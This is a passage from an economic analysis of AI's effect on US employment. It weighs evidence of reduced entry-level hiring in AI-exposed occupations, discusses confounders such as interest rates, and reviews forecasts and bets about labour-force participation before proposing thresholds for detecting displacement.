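Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) made this comparison in *AI and Jobs* for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank. They sorted occupations into fifths using Felten's score and calculated the share of workers in each fifth who were outside the labour force a year later. That share was lowest in the most exposed fifth and had stayed roughly flat since 2022. Four other exposure measures gave broadly similar results. Exposed workers also moved into less exposed occupations less often than in 2018.

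This is the most direct test of whether AI is pushing people out of the labour force, and it showed no sign of this. The test should also be more sensitive than the national participation rate. In the extreme case where employers turned all the time saved by AI into job losses, prime-age participation would fall by about 0.1 percentage points a year. If everyone who left came from the most exposed fifth of workers, that group's yearly exit rate would rise by about 0.6 percentage points.

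But the test would miss some exits. It follows people for only one year, so someone who loses a job, searches for 14 months and then gives up still counts as in the labour force. The CPS also samples addresses, so it loses anyone who moves house. And the test starts with people who have jobs, so it leaves out graduates who never get one. Eckhardt and Goldschlag looked for visible changes in their charts and did not calculate how small a rise they could have detected. The last people they could follow were working in about mid-2024, so their result is evidence against a large wave of exits by mid-2025 but does not cover 2026.

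Eckhardt and Goldschlag's unemployment figures show how much the choice of exposure score can matter. On one score, unemployment rose between 2022 and early 2025 by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and by 0.94 points in the least exposed. The difference-in-differences estimate is therefore −0.64 points, so exposed workers did better. On two other scores, exposed workers did slightly worse than everyone else, by 0.2 and 0.3 points. Part of the contrast arises because these estimates compare exposed workers with everyone else rather than with the least exposed fifth. Eckhardt and Goldschlag also note that both of those scores came from asking language models which jobs were exposed.

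### Fewer young people in exposed occupations

The clearest losses are among the youngest workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used payroll records from ADP, a company that handles pay for other firms. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. The 19% gap comes from dividing one by the other:

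1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 0.19

By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell after 2022 in the most exposed occupations, at least as much as in the least exposed ones, whereas a wave of layoffs would have raised it.

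Some details suggest that AI contributed to the losses. They were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them. Young workers' employment did not show the same decline in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work. The link between automated use and falling employment was strongest at ages 22 to 25 and weakened steadily with age. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations also fell furthest, by about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most.

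Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless describe the gap as a pattern, not a measured effect of AI. Education is the biggest complication. In a sample of firms followed since 2018, young workers' employment grew by 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation reduced the difference to 9.1 points, with a standard error of 5.3. The smaller figure is the better estimate if something other than AI hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. But if AI is best at what people learn in college, controlling for education removes part of its effect.

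The groups had also diverged before ChatGPT. Young workers in exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others by mid-2020, then lost that advantage by November 2022. They then fell about 17 points behind. A correction of the pandemic boom alone should have ended once the advantage was gone, so the further decline is evidence that something else was happening.

The size of the gap is less certain outside the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. For 2022 to 2024, the American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a gap of 2.2 points between the most and least exposed fifths, with a margin of error that includes zero. The ADP gap for the same years is 13.2 points. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources give similar gaps of 21.3 and 23.1 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration,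 where the government survey shows young people's employment growing faster in the most exposed jobs. Changes in the survey's population weights may explain part of this.

### Interest rates and the timing of the decline

Government records show a similar decline. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses data that link employers to their employees. These records do not give occupations, so Tucker grouped jobs by industry and state, which means that a bank's accountants and cleaners count as equally exposed. After statistical adjustments, employment of people aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed fifth of these groups fell by 12% over the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release. It held steady in less exposed industries. As in the payroll data, the main cause was a drop in hiring.

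Tucker attributes up to a quarter of this relative decline, or about three of the 12 points, to changes in monetary policy through 2023. Others, including Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) in *Looking for the Ladder*, had already suggested that interest rates might explain the payroll results instead. But Tucker did not find that the most exposed industries were especially sensitive to unexpected rate changes, or that rates could explain how quickly hiring fell.

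The Stanford team had addressed the same question about two months before Tucker's paper appeared, in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). They showed that occupations exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. In their August revision, allowing for this sensitivity changed the difference only from 17.9 points to 17.8. The sensitivity measure comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may understate how much the 2022 rate rises hurt office work.

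The two teams disagree more about when the decline began. Tucker found that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for firm-wide changes, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and they concluded that other factors had caused at least part of the earlier fall. The later date is more consistent with AI as the cause, because few people used generative AI at work in early 2023. It could hardly have taken over enough work by then to reduce hiring, although some employers may have hired less in anticipation. The evidence for 2024 is also uncertain, because the estimates that allow for firm-wide changes became more sensitive to technical choices in the August revision.

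Two other findings weaken the case that AI is responsible. Meng and Chen report from a companion study that young workers in exposed jobs suffered similar relative declines during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that much of the link between AI exposure and weaker entry-level hiring disappears after accounting for remote work. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce that result with payroll data.

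### Where the missing young workers went

Payroll records cover only people who have jobs at the firms in the sample. A graduate those firms did not hire could be unemployed, at university, or working at a café or start-up, and only some of these outcomes lower participation. The CPS can help distinguish between them, though its samples of young people are small.

Atkinson and Yamco found that the share of workers aged 20 to 24 in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. They averaged the data over 12 months to reduce sampling error. Layoffs had not risen, and unemployed people from exposed occupations were finding work about as often as others. The main change was that fewer people moved straight from outside the labour force into an exposed job, as students do when they start work after graduating. Since November 2023, the share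 of young people entering the labour force who found such a job in their first month had dropped by more than three percentage points.

Massenkoff and McCrory found something similar among people aged 22 to 25. After ChatGPT's release, the rate at which people this age started jobs in the most exposed occupations was on average 14% lower than in 2022, though the result is only just statistically significant. The rate did not fall for workers over 25. Massenkoff and McCrory point out that the young people who didn't start these jobs may have stayed in their existing jobs, taken different ones or gone back to school.

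Most young people who missed out on jobs seem to have kept looking. The employment rate of people aged 18 to 24 fell by more than two percentage points between April 2023 and December 2025, according to research by William Rodgers and Alice Kassens at the St. Louis Fed, reported by CIO Dive. The fall came mainly from higher unemployment and much less from people leaving the labour force. A general fall in job openings explained the largest share of young workers' problems, according to the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026). Demand for AI-related jobs also mattered, especially for new graduates. Unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years before, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

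Atkinson and Yamco calculate that the whole decline in AI-exposed jobs among young people would add only 0.1 percentage points to the national unemployment rate if everyone affected became unemployed. If they had all left the labour force instead, the overall participation rate would have fallen by about 0.05 points, about a fifth of the smallest monthly change that counts as statistically significant. Hardly any of that fall would appear in the prime-age rate, which excludes people under 25.

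### Why the results differ

Studies of workers of all ages mostly find little effect from AI. Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among those whose exposure score was zero. Since ChatGPT's release, the exposed group's rate had risen slightly relative to the other group's, but by too little to distinguish from zero. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, examined whether the mix of occupations was changing unusually fast. Datamation's *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) reports that the mix was changing a little faster than in the past, but that this faster change began before AI was widely used. The Lab's later work compares exposed occupations with a weighted mix of less exposed ones and finds no clear relative decline in the exposed group.

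Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard compared Danish workplaces where employers encourage staff to use AI with workplaces where they do not. This comes closer to measuring AI itself than an occupational score does. Young workers' employment had declined in Denmark too, but according to Meng and Chen, the decline was not concentrated in the workplaces that encouraged AI use. If AI were the main cause, the decline probably would have been concentrated there, unless employers everywhere had become cautious about hiring juniors.

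| Study | Data | People compared | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eckhardt and Goldschlag | CPS, to 2025 | All workers | No rise in exits from the labour force |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | CPS, to early 2026 | All workers | No clear change in unemployment |
| Budget Lab | CPS, to early 2026 | All workers | No clear change in employment |
| Atkinson and Yamco | CPS, to September 2025 | Ages 20–24 | Share in exposed jobs down from 16.4% to 15.5% |
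| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | ADP payrolls, to June 2026 | Ages 22–25 | 19% gap |
| Tucker | Employer records, to mid-2025 | Ages 22–24 | 12% decline |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workplaces | Early-career workers | Decline not concentrated where employers encourage AI |

Differences in the ages of the workers studied explain much of the conflict. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even a 19% gap in their exposed jobs has little effect on the total. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. A study of all workers could easily miss the young workers' losses.

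The findings also differ because researchers compare different things. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) contrasts Tucker's results with those of Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis, who found that employment grew in sectors more exposed to AI. Both could be right if AI helps a sector expand while its firms hire experienced people instead of beginners. But that can't fully explain the difference, because Matthew Baird and colleagues found that firms adopting GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, tended to hire more entry-level software engineers.

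The Danish result is harder to reconcile with the American ones, and suggests that at least part of the decline among young workers has a cause other than AI use in their own workplace. The decline in hiring is well supported, since payrolls, employer records and the CPS all show it, but AI could account for anything from a small part of it to most of it. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* goes further and calls claims of harm to particular groups premature.

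### What the null results rule out

A null result is an estimate that cannot be distinguished statistically from no effect. It may mean that exposed workers have lost no jobs to AI, or that the data are too imprecise to show the loss. The width of the confidence interval helps distinguish these possibilities. An interval from −0.2% to +0.2% would rule out any important effect on employment, but an interval from −5% to +8% would not.

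Meng and Chen, in a version of their paper from November 2026, worked out how much job loss such intervals leave possible. They assumed that employment in each occupation responds to AI as follows:

change in log employment = −q × D × u

Here u is the occupation's observed exposure, and D converts exposure into the share of work time that people spend using AI. q measures how strongly employment falls in response, with zero meaning no job losses from AI.

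Workers report saving about 0.36 hours for each hour they spend using AI. If employers turned every saved hour into lower employment, which Meng and Chen call full conversion, q would be 0.36. For data entry keyers, u is 0.67 and D is 0.46 in the main calculation, so AI would be involved in about 31% of their working time. Full conversion would lower their log employment by 0.11, a loss of about one job in ten.

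Meng and Chen next re-estimated the Budget Lab's comparison with CPS data from early 2022 to early 2026. Employment in the more exposed group rose by about 1.3% relative to the less exposed group, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.0% to +7.6%. Their figures imply that the more exposed group spent about 13 percentage points more of its time using AI. Full conversion (q = 0.36) would therefore have lowered its relative employment by 0.36 × 13, or roughly 4.6%, which is just inside the interval. The largest q compatible with the data is 0.39.

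The table gives the same limit for the other comparisons. One repeats an earlier study by Bharat Chandar, and another uses a government survey of employers.

| Comparison | Largest q compatible with the data | q under full conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab design, early 2022 to early 2026 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| The same, after removing the 2015–19 trend | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Chandar's design, late 2022 to early 2025 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
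| Employer survey, 686 occupations, May 2022 to May 2025 | 0.54–0.63 | 0.35 |

None of these comparisons rules out full conversion. Full conversion would also have lowered prime-age participation by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, according to the earlier estimates, so the null results don't rule out a fall of that size either.

Meng and Chen also applied the Budget Lab calculation to 2015–19, before offices used generative AI, and again got an upper limit of 0.39. The limit mostly reflects how imprecise the survey is, because even when there were no AI time savings, the method would have failed to rule out that they were turning into job losses on a large scale.

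The best single estimate is a small gain in exposed jobs, which is still evidence against full conversion. If sampling errors follow the usual bell curve, a result like this is about five times as likely if AI has no effect as if employers turn all the saved time into job cuts. An economist who had thought these two cases equally likely should now put the odds at five to one against full conversion. The result is less than twice as likely under no effect as under half conversion, so it is only weak evidence against smaller job losses.

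Small technical choices can change the conclusion when the limit is this close to the benchmark. In an earlier round of calculations, the version that removes the 2015–19 trend appeared to exclude full conversion. Meng and Chen had estimated its margin of error from 499 random resamples of the data. When they increased the number of resamples to nearly two million, that version no longer excluded full conversion.

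### What the calculation takes for granted

The figure of 0.39 depends on the usual assumptions of a difference-in-differences comparison. Meng and Chen also assume that employment responds equally strongly to AI time in every occupation, that the mix of occupations within each group stays fixed, and that the people who report their AI use resemble those in the employment data. They made some choices, such as which occupations to include, after seeing the relevant results.

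The most doubtful assumption is that time spent using AI rises in proportion to exposure. Across 22 broad groups of occupations, Meng and Chen found a much weaker relationship, with a slope of 0.23 rather than the 1 that proportionality would give. Workers in exposed occupations may therefore use AI only a little more than others. If that slope held for individual occupations, the upper limit on q would be about 1.7 instead of 0.39, and the null results would rule out almost nothing. But the slope is uncertain, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.56, and averages for broad groups may not describe the occupations within them.

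Spillovers could instead make the measured gap exaggerate the net loss of employment, if people who lose exposed jobs move into less exposed ones. The largest real job losses consistent with a given interval would then be smaller than the calculation suggests.

The Danish data appear to be more informative. Meng and Chen's figures for Denmark imply that encouraging AI use lowered the early-career share of a workplace's staff, about 8%, by at most 0.33 percentage points. If only young workers lose jobs, that limits the loss to about 0.36% of all staff. Encouragement raises the share of workers who use AI by about 35 points, and users save about 3% of their time, so it saves roughly 1% of all working hours. At most about a third of the saved time could then have become job losses. This limit holds only if the additional users save as much time as existing ones, and it covers only young workers,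 because job losses among older staff would not lower the early-career share.

Comparing unemployment rates could miss many job losses caused by AI. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that they could detect a rise of about one percentage point in the exposed group's unemployment rate relative to the comparison group's. For a group that makes up a quarter of the US labour force, that is more than 400,000 people. A "Great Recession for white-collar workers" that doubled the group's unemployment rate from 3% to 6% would be clearly visible. Gradual displacement might not be, because people do not stay unemployed indefinitely. Meng and Chen assume that only some job losses lead to unemployment, and that 45% of unemployed people find work or leave the labour force each month. On those assumptions, the number of people unemployed because of AI at the end of an average month would equal only 2.8% of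 all the jobs lost to AI since November 2022. The rest of those affected would have found other work or left the labour force, and a comparison of unemployment rates cannot show how many did each.

Null results will become more informative if people use AI more. Suppose the difference between the two groups in time spent using AI doubled, and each hour of use still saved as much time. If employers turned all the saved time into job cuts, the relative employment loss would be about 9%, well outside an interval as wide as the present one. A null result would then be strong evidence that employers were not turning most of the saved time into job cuts. To draw that conclusion, researchers would also need to measure how many hours people in each occupation spend using AI.

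## Choosing indicators and setting thresholds

Comparing workers by exposure takes detailed data and a lot of time, so most people watching for AI displacement still rely on headline figures. These figures change at different stages. An employer that needs less work done might first cut hours or stop advertising jobs, then hire fewer beginners, and only later lay people off. Participation falls last, when some people without work stop looking for it.

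### Nine indicators compared

| Indicator | What it catches | Delay | Noise | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime-age participation rate | People who stop looking for work | Months to years | About ±0.4 points in a month | Recessions, generational trends |
| Prime-age employment–population ratio | Everyone without a job, looking or not | About a month after a job loss | About ±0.4 points in a month | Recessions |
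| Unemployment rate | People without work who keep looking | About a month after a job loss | A monthly change of 0.1 points means little | Recessions; people giving up |
| Job-finding rate | Unemployed people taking longer to find work | One to several months | High, because the sample of unemployed people is small | Any slowdown in hiring |
| Hiring of people in their twenties | Entry-level jobs that never open | A few months | High in the CPS, lower in large payroll samples | Interest rates, remote work |
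| Average weekly hours | Employers cutting hours instead of jobs | Short | Small changes disappear in rounding | Changes in the mix of industries |
| Vacancies | Jobs that employers stop trying to fill | Short | High | The business cycle |
| Payroll records | Changes in employment, sometimes by age and occupation | Weeks to months | Low over a year, high in a single month | Which firms the records cover |
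| Employers' stated reasons for layoffs | Layoffs that firms blame on AI | None | High, because a few large firms dominate | Firms' motives for naming AI or keeping quiet |

The employment–population ratio is the best single measure of net job losses, because it falls whether or not people keep looking for work. Suppose it fell by five points among prime-age people, a loss of 6.5 million jobs. If a quarter of those who lost jobs left the labour force, the prime-age unemployment rate would rise from 3.6% to 8.2%. If three-quarters left, as happened in the places affected by robots and Chinese imports, the rate would rise to only 5.3%.

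The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, which is a drawback of using it to trigger policy. Anthropic's economic policy framework (2026) uses it this way, with one group of measures for unemployment of about 5% and a stronger group for about 10%. The company chose the unemployment rate because it is widely understood and regularly measured, and suggests also watching participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of income. If most displaced workers stopped looking, millions of people could lose their jobs while unemployment stayed near the lower trigger.

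A user of Manifold, a play-money prediction market, raised the same problem in the comments on *Will AI take 50% of human jobs before 2045?* The user imagined that AI took 60% of jobs and half of the people affected gave up looking for work, and thought unemployment would be 30%. It would be 43%, because people who stop looking are also left out of the labour force, the rate's denominator, but that is still well below 60%. The market's creator changed the rules in response.

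The quicker indicators have their own problems. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that economists had expected employers to add 90,000 jobs that month, and that revisions removed another 78,000 from the previous two months. Berger considers an occasional month of job losses normal now that the labour force is growing slowly. The median length of unemployment reached a five-year high of 12.2 weeks in November, but only because short-term unemployment had fallen.

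Hours worked could reveal time savings that do not eliminate jobs, but only if workers go home earlier. Forecasters quoted in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, a set of public forecasts about AI and work, point out that people may finish sooner and spend the rest of the day on something else, since they have little reason to give the saved time back to their employer. One forecaster also doubts that AI was the immediate cause of most of the layoffs blamed on it so far. A firm that hired too many people may prefer to say it is adopting new technology.

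Several indicators together are more informative than any one alone. If AI were displacing office workers, hiring of beginners and job-finding rates in exposed occupations should fall first, unemployment should rise among people who had worked in those occupations, and participation should fall some months later. Ageing would lower overall participation without any of the earlier changes.

### The case for participation

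Participation has three advantages as a measure of lasting job loss. It falls when people give up looking for work, monthly prime-age figures go back more than half a century, and no trader or company could plausibly manipulate it. In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, Chandar interprets the question of whether AI will cause net job losses as whether AI will raise or lower the prime-age participation rate.

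A large, lasting fall would also be hard to explain by known causes. If the prime-age rate fell by five points in five years and stayed there, a recession as deep as that of 2007–09 would account for a little over one point, and its effect would fade within about eight years. The policies examined earlier would account for a few tenths of a point more. The decline after 1997 took 18 years to reach 3.4 points. Something new would have to explain most of the fall, and AI would be an obvious candidate.

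The argument is much weaker for falls of half a percentage point or one point, which are the sizes people have debated so far.

### A survey of economists and other forecasters

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues provide the most detailed forecasts of participation in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Only a small fraction of the 4,866 experts they contacted took part. The participating economists were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted the economists' answers.

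Respondents gave forecasts for three scenarios of AI progress by 2030, and an overall forecast. In the "rapid progress" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can do years of research in months or days, outperform freelance programmers, paralegals and clerical workers, and run robots that help in any home or factory. The scenario describes only what AI can do, so respondents had to judge how quickly firms would adopt it. On average, economists gave this scenario a 14% chance.

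| Economists' median forecast of participation, ages 16 and over | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Taking everything into account | 61.0% | 58.3% |
| Slow progress | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| Rapid progress | About 59% | 55.0% |

Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall to 55% to AI, or about 10 million people. They started from the February 2026 rate of 62% and used the slow scenario to represent a future with little displacement:

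- fall with rapid progress = 62 − 55 = 7 points
- fall with slow progress = 62 − 59.2 = 2.8 points
- difference = 4.2 points, or 60% of the fall

Applied to about 270 million adults, 4.2 points is 11 million people, which they rounded down because the calculation is imprecise.

Nobody in the survey forecast AI's share directly, and the estimate depends heavily on the slow scenario. That scenario still includes AI that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, so the subtraction may remove some of AI's effect. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the two scenarios might also differ in ways other than AI. A different baseline would change the estimate even more. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, notes that the Congressional Budget Office projects participation of about 62.2% in 2050. AI would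 account for the whole fall if that projection were the baseline.

The 10 million are people missing from the labour force, although the paper calls them lost jobs. Employment would fall further if unemployment also rose, and the economists expected the unemployment rate to reach 6% in the rapid scenario. With participation at 55%, that implies an employment–population ratio of about 51.7%, close to the pandemic low of 51.3%.

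The economists were also very unsure, with a typical 80% range of 45.5% to 61% for participation in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly. They disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI would improve.

### Public forecasts and bets

Users of Metaculus, a website that combines their predictions, have answered *What will be the prime-age (25-54) labor force participation rate*. Their median forecast falls from 82.3% for the earliest year to 55.5% for the fourth and 5.4% for the ninth and last. The economists did not expect a fall nearly this large, even with rapid progress. Metaculus users do not stake money, and *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* argues that forecasting contests without stakes have too few participants and too little reward for accuracy. A Metaculus employee replied that the site's labour tournament has a $35,000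 prize pool and paid professional forecasters.

Expectations for the next few years are much less dramatic. In late 2025, forecasters answering *Will the U.S. employment to population ratio fall below 50% before 2027?* (will_aldred, 2024) put the chance at 0.3%. They gave an 8% chance that the ratio would fall below its pandemic low in any month of 2030, "due to AI or otherwise".

Forecasters on Metaculus's labour hub expect total employment to be 1% above its 2025 level in 2027, 0.5% below it in 2030 and 4% below it in 2035. The BLS projects growth of about 3% over a decade, so the 2035 forecast is about 7% lower than the BLS projection. To see how much of this gap is due to AI, Metaculus also asks what would happen if AI stopped improving, and what would happen if the economy kept growing. This is better than assuming that AI explains the whole gap, but it still depends on forecasters'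 judgement.

In Manifold's market *In 20 years, will the employment:population ratio for prime-age Americans*, traders using play money give a 50% chance that the ratio will be below 70% in 2043. The market grew out of a Twitter debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Daniel Colson, who suggested the question. The ratio was 80.7% in November 2026, so it would have to fall by more than ten points, equivalent to about 14 million jobs.

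Hanson had earlier tried to avoid labour statistics. In *AI Boom Bet Offers*, on Overcoming Bias, he offered 20-to-1 odds that computer and electronics hardware would not rise above 5% of the US economy by 2025, reasoning that mass automation would need a lot of hardware. Retirements cannot affect that measure, but a data-centre boom could raise it even if nobody lost a job.

Other bets use thresholds that only very large job losses would cross. The writer Freddie deBoer offered the blogger Scott Alexander a bet with 17 conditions, all of which must hold on 14 February 2029 for deBoer to win. According to Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, one condition is that prime-age participation is at least 68%. The rate could fall by 15 percentage points, or nearly 20 million people, without breaking that condition. Such a low threshold makes a false alarm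 unlikely, but it would also miss disastrous job losses.

In 2017 the economist Donald Boudreaux offered to bet $10,000 that yearly participation would not fall below its record low of 58.1% in any of the next 20 years. No one had accepted by 2025, when he stood by the offer in Cafe Hayek's *A Bet Not Taken (But My Offer Of It Remains Open!)* and noted that people now feared AI as well as robots. Grilo did find a taker for a bet on unemployment, described in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*, staking $2,000 against $1,000 that the US rate would be below 8% in 2027.

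### How a forecast can come true for the wrong reason

None of these thresholds requires AI to be the cause. The table shows how other causes could affect them.

| Forecast or bet | Recession | New population controls | Ageing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues: 55% participation in 2050 | A severe one could take off 1.6 points | Took off 0.4 points in 2026 | Explains much of the expected fall |
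| Cafe Hayek: below 58.1% in any year to 2036 | Could take off 1.6 points | Took off 0.4 points in 2026 | The BLS expects about 61% by the mid-2030s |
| Metaculus: prime-age participation | Could take off 1.1 points | Probably under 0.1 points in 2026 | Small, but generations differ |
| Manifold: prime-age employment below 70% in 2043 | A sudden shutdown could be enough | Matters only near 70% | Small |
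| Grilo: unemployment of 8% in 2027 | Could settle the bet by itself | Very small | Very small |

Recessions are the greatest danger to the bets on employment and unemployment. US unemployment was above 8% for most of 2009 to 2012, long before generative AI. The prime-age employment–population ratio fell just below 70% in April 2020, when the pandemic closed businesses. If a similar month decided the Hanson–Colson question, the side that expects AI to take jobs would win.

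Population ageing has the most effect on participation rates that include everyone aged 16 and over. The Metaculus question *Will the USA's Labor Force Participation Rate be lower in 2023*, which used 2018 as the comparison year, resolved yes, although prime-age participation rose between 2019 and 2024.

New population controls have already made one forecast look less accurate than it was. The economics blog Calculated Risk predicted in *Question #4 for 2026* (2025) that overall participation would fall to around 62.3% by December 2026, mainly because of the age mix. The published rate for November was 61.8%, half a point lower. Without the new controls it would have been about 62.2% or 62.3%, so the forecast was nearly right about people's behaviour.

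The survey by Karger and colleagues has the same problem. It opened before the new controls appeared and gave the January 2025 rate of 62.6% as its starting point. The economists' median forecast for 2030 was 1.6 points lower. The new controls alone lowered the rate by a quarter of that amount.

Good Judgment Open's *What will be the US civilian labor force participation rate* (2025) used the first release for December 2025, which gives a quick and clear answer. But a bet on the change between December 2025 and a later month would compare figures based on different population estimates, even if it used the first published figure for each month.

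### A better criterion

*We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* recommends large official statistics because nobody can observe whether AI caused a change. That rule is sensible for a bet, but an analyst who wants evidence about AI needs to add conditions that make other explanations unlikely. The version below tests whether prime-age participation in 2029 is low enough to suggest displacement.

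**A consistent series.** The analyst calculates participation separately for men and women in each five-year age group, then combines the groups using their 2025 population shares:

adjusted rate = Σ (group's share in 2025 × group's participation rate now)

This removes the effect of changes in the age mix and most of the effect of new population controls. The rules should also cover missing data, since the government shutdown prevented the October 2025 survey. It is better to agree beforehand what to do if the official source stops publishing. Participants in a discussion of the Grilo–Manheim bet suggested using a similar source, appointing an arbiter or calling off the bet.

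A twelve-month average removes regular seasonal patterns and reduces the effect of unusual months such as June 2026, but a sudden fall takes a year to show up in full.

The baseline needs to be set before the 2029 figure is known, because an analyst who chose it afterwards could make almost any result look like displacement, or like nothing unusual. The August 2026 BLS projection has the rate falling about 0.07 points a year from 83.6% in 2025, which gives a baseline of 83.3% for 2029.

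**A rule for recessions.** If a recession occurs, raising the threshold is better than cancelling the test, though cancelling would be simpler. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of automation-related job losses happen in the first year of recessions, so cancelling could discard most of the evidence. The threshold would rise by 0.14 points for every 1% of output lost relative to a forecast made in advance, which is the largest effect Cajner and colleagues found for prime-age people. A 3% loss of output would raise the threshold by about 0.4 points.

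**Losses concentrated among exposed workers.** The analyst chooses an AI exposure score beforehand and follows people who were working a year earlier. At least half of the additional exits from the labour force should come from the most exposed fifth of these workers. A shortfall of 1.4 points that built up evenly over four years would require an additional 0.35% of the prime-age population to leave each year. If half of those exits came from the most exposed fifth, that group's yearly exit rate would rise by about 1.1 percentage points, and everyone else's by about 0.3 points. If a recession or policy affected all occupations equally, every group's exit rate would rise by about 0.4 points.

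This last condition would miss people who never got a first job. If participation fell mostly among new graduates, the test could fail even though AI was responsible, so the hiring of people in their twenties needs to be tracked separately.

### How large a fall would be convincing

A fall in the participation rate is convincing only if it is larger than the other causes could plausibly produce. The table gives an allowance for each of these causes over the four years from 2025 to 2029.

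| Cause | Allowance | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | 0.4 points | 90% margin for the difference between two yearly averages |
| Error in the expected trend | 0.6 points | Difference between Hornstein and Kudlyak's 2019 and 2026 estimates for 2024 |
| Policy changes | 0.3 points | Upper estimate for pandemic child care subsidies |
| New population controls | 0.1 points | Slightly more than the likely effect in 2026 |
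| **Total without a recession** | **1.4 points** | |
| Recession as severe as 2007–09 | 1.1 points | 8.1% of output × 0.14 |
| **Total with a severe recession** | **2.5 points** | |

Based on the correlations implied by the BLS's significance thresholds, a yearly average has a standard error of about 0.16 points, compared with 0.22 for a single month. The sampling allowance for a difference between two separate years is therefore 1.645 × √2 × 0.16, or about 0.4 points.

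Without a recession, the adjusted prime-age rate in 2029 would have to be below 81.9% (83.3% minus 1.4 percentage points) to meet the threshold. After a severe recession, it would have to be below 80.8%, the published rate's low in 2015.

The recession rule is necessary because without it, the test could have given a false alarm in 2012, a decade before ChatGPT. The yearly prime-age rate fell from 83.1% in 2008 to 81.4% in 2012, a drop of 1.7 points. A fall from 83.6% in 2025 to 81.9% in 2029 would be just as large.

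Adding the allowances is cautious because it assumes all the causes push participation down at once. If the four causes other than recession were independent, their combined allowance would be the square root of the sum of the squared allowances, or about 0.8 points. A shortfall between 0.8 and 1.4 points would therefore justify a closer look at exposed workers, but would not be convincing by itself.

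However, the trend allowance of 0.6 points may be too small. Two past BLS projections missed the prime-age rate by 2.4 and 3.7 points over about ten years. If errors grow steadily, they would reach 1.0 to 1.5 points after four years. An allowance of 1.5 points would raise the threshold for periods without a recession to 2.3 points, but it would partly count recessions twice, because a deep recession contributed to the larger error.

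Even the 1.4-point threshold is several times the extreme-case estimate of 0.3 to 0.4 points for AI's effect by mid-2026. A 1.4-point fall corresponds to about 1.8 million people leaving the labour force. If they were a quarter of everyone who had lost work, 7.3 million fewer prime-age people would have jobs, and prime-age unemployment would be about 8.7%. The problem would be obvious without the participation rate, though the rate would help to show how many people had stopped looking for work.

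If three-quarters of those without work had stopped looking, the same threshold would mean only 2.4 million fewer people in work. Prime-age unemployment would be about 4.2%, which most people would consider healthy. Participation is most useful in this case, because the fall in employment would mostly not show up in the unemployment rate.

By late 2026 there was no such shortfall. The published prime-age rate averaged about 83.7% over the 12 months to October 2026, slightly above the 83.5% that the BLS projection implies for the year. The June reading of 83.3% had caused alarm, but it lowered the 12-month average by less than 0.1 percentage points.
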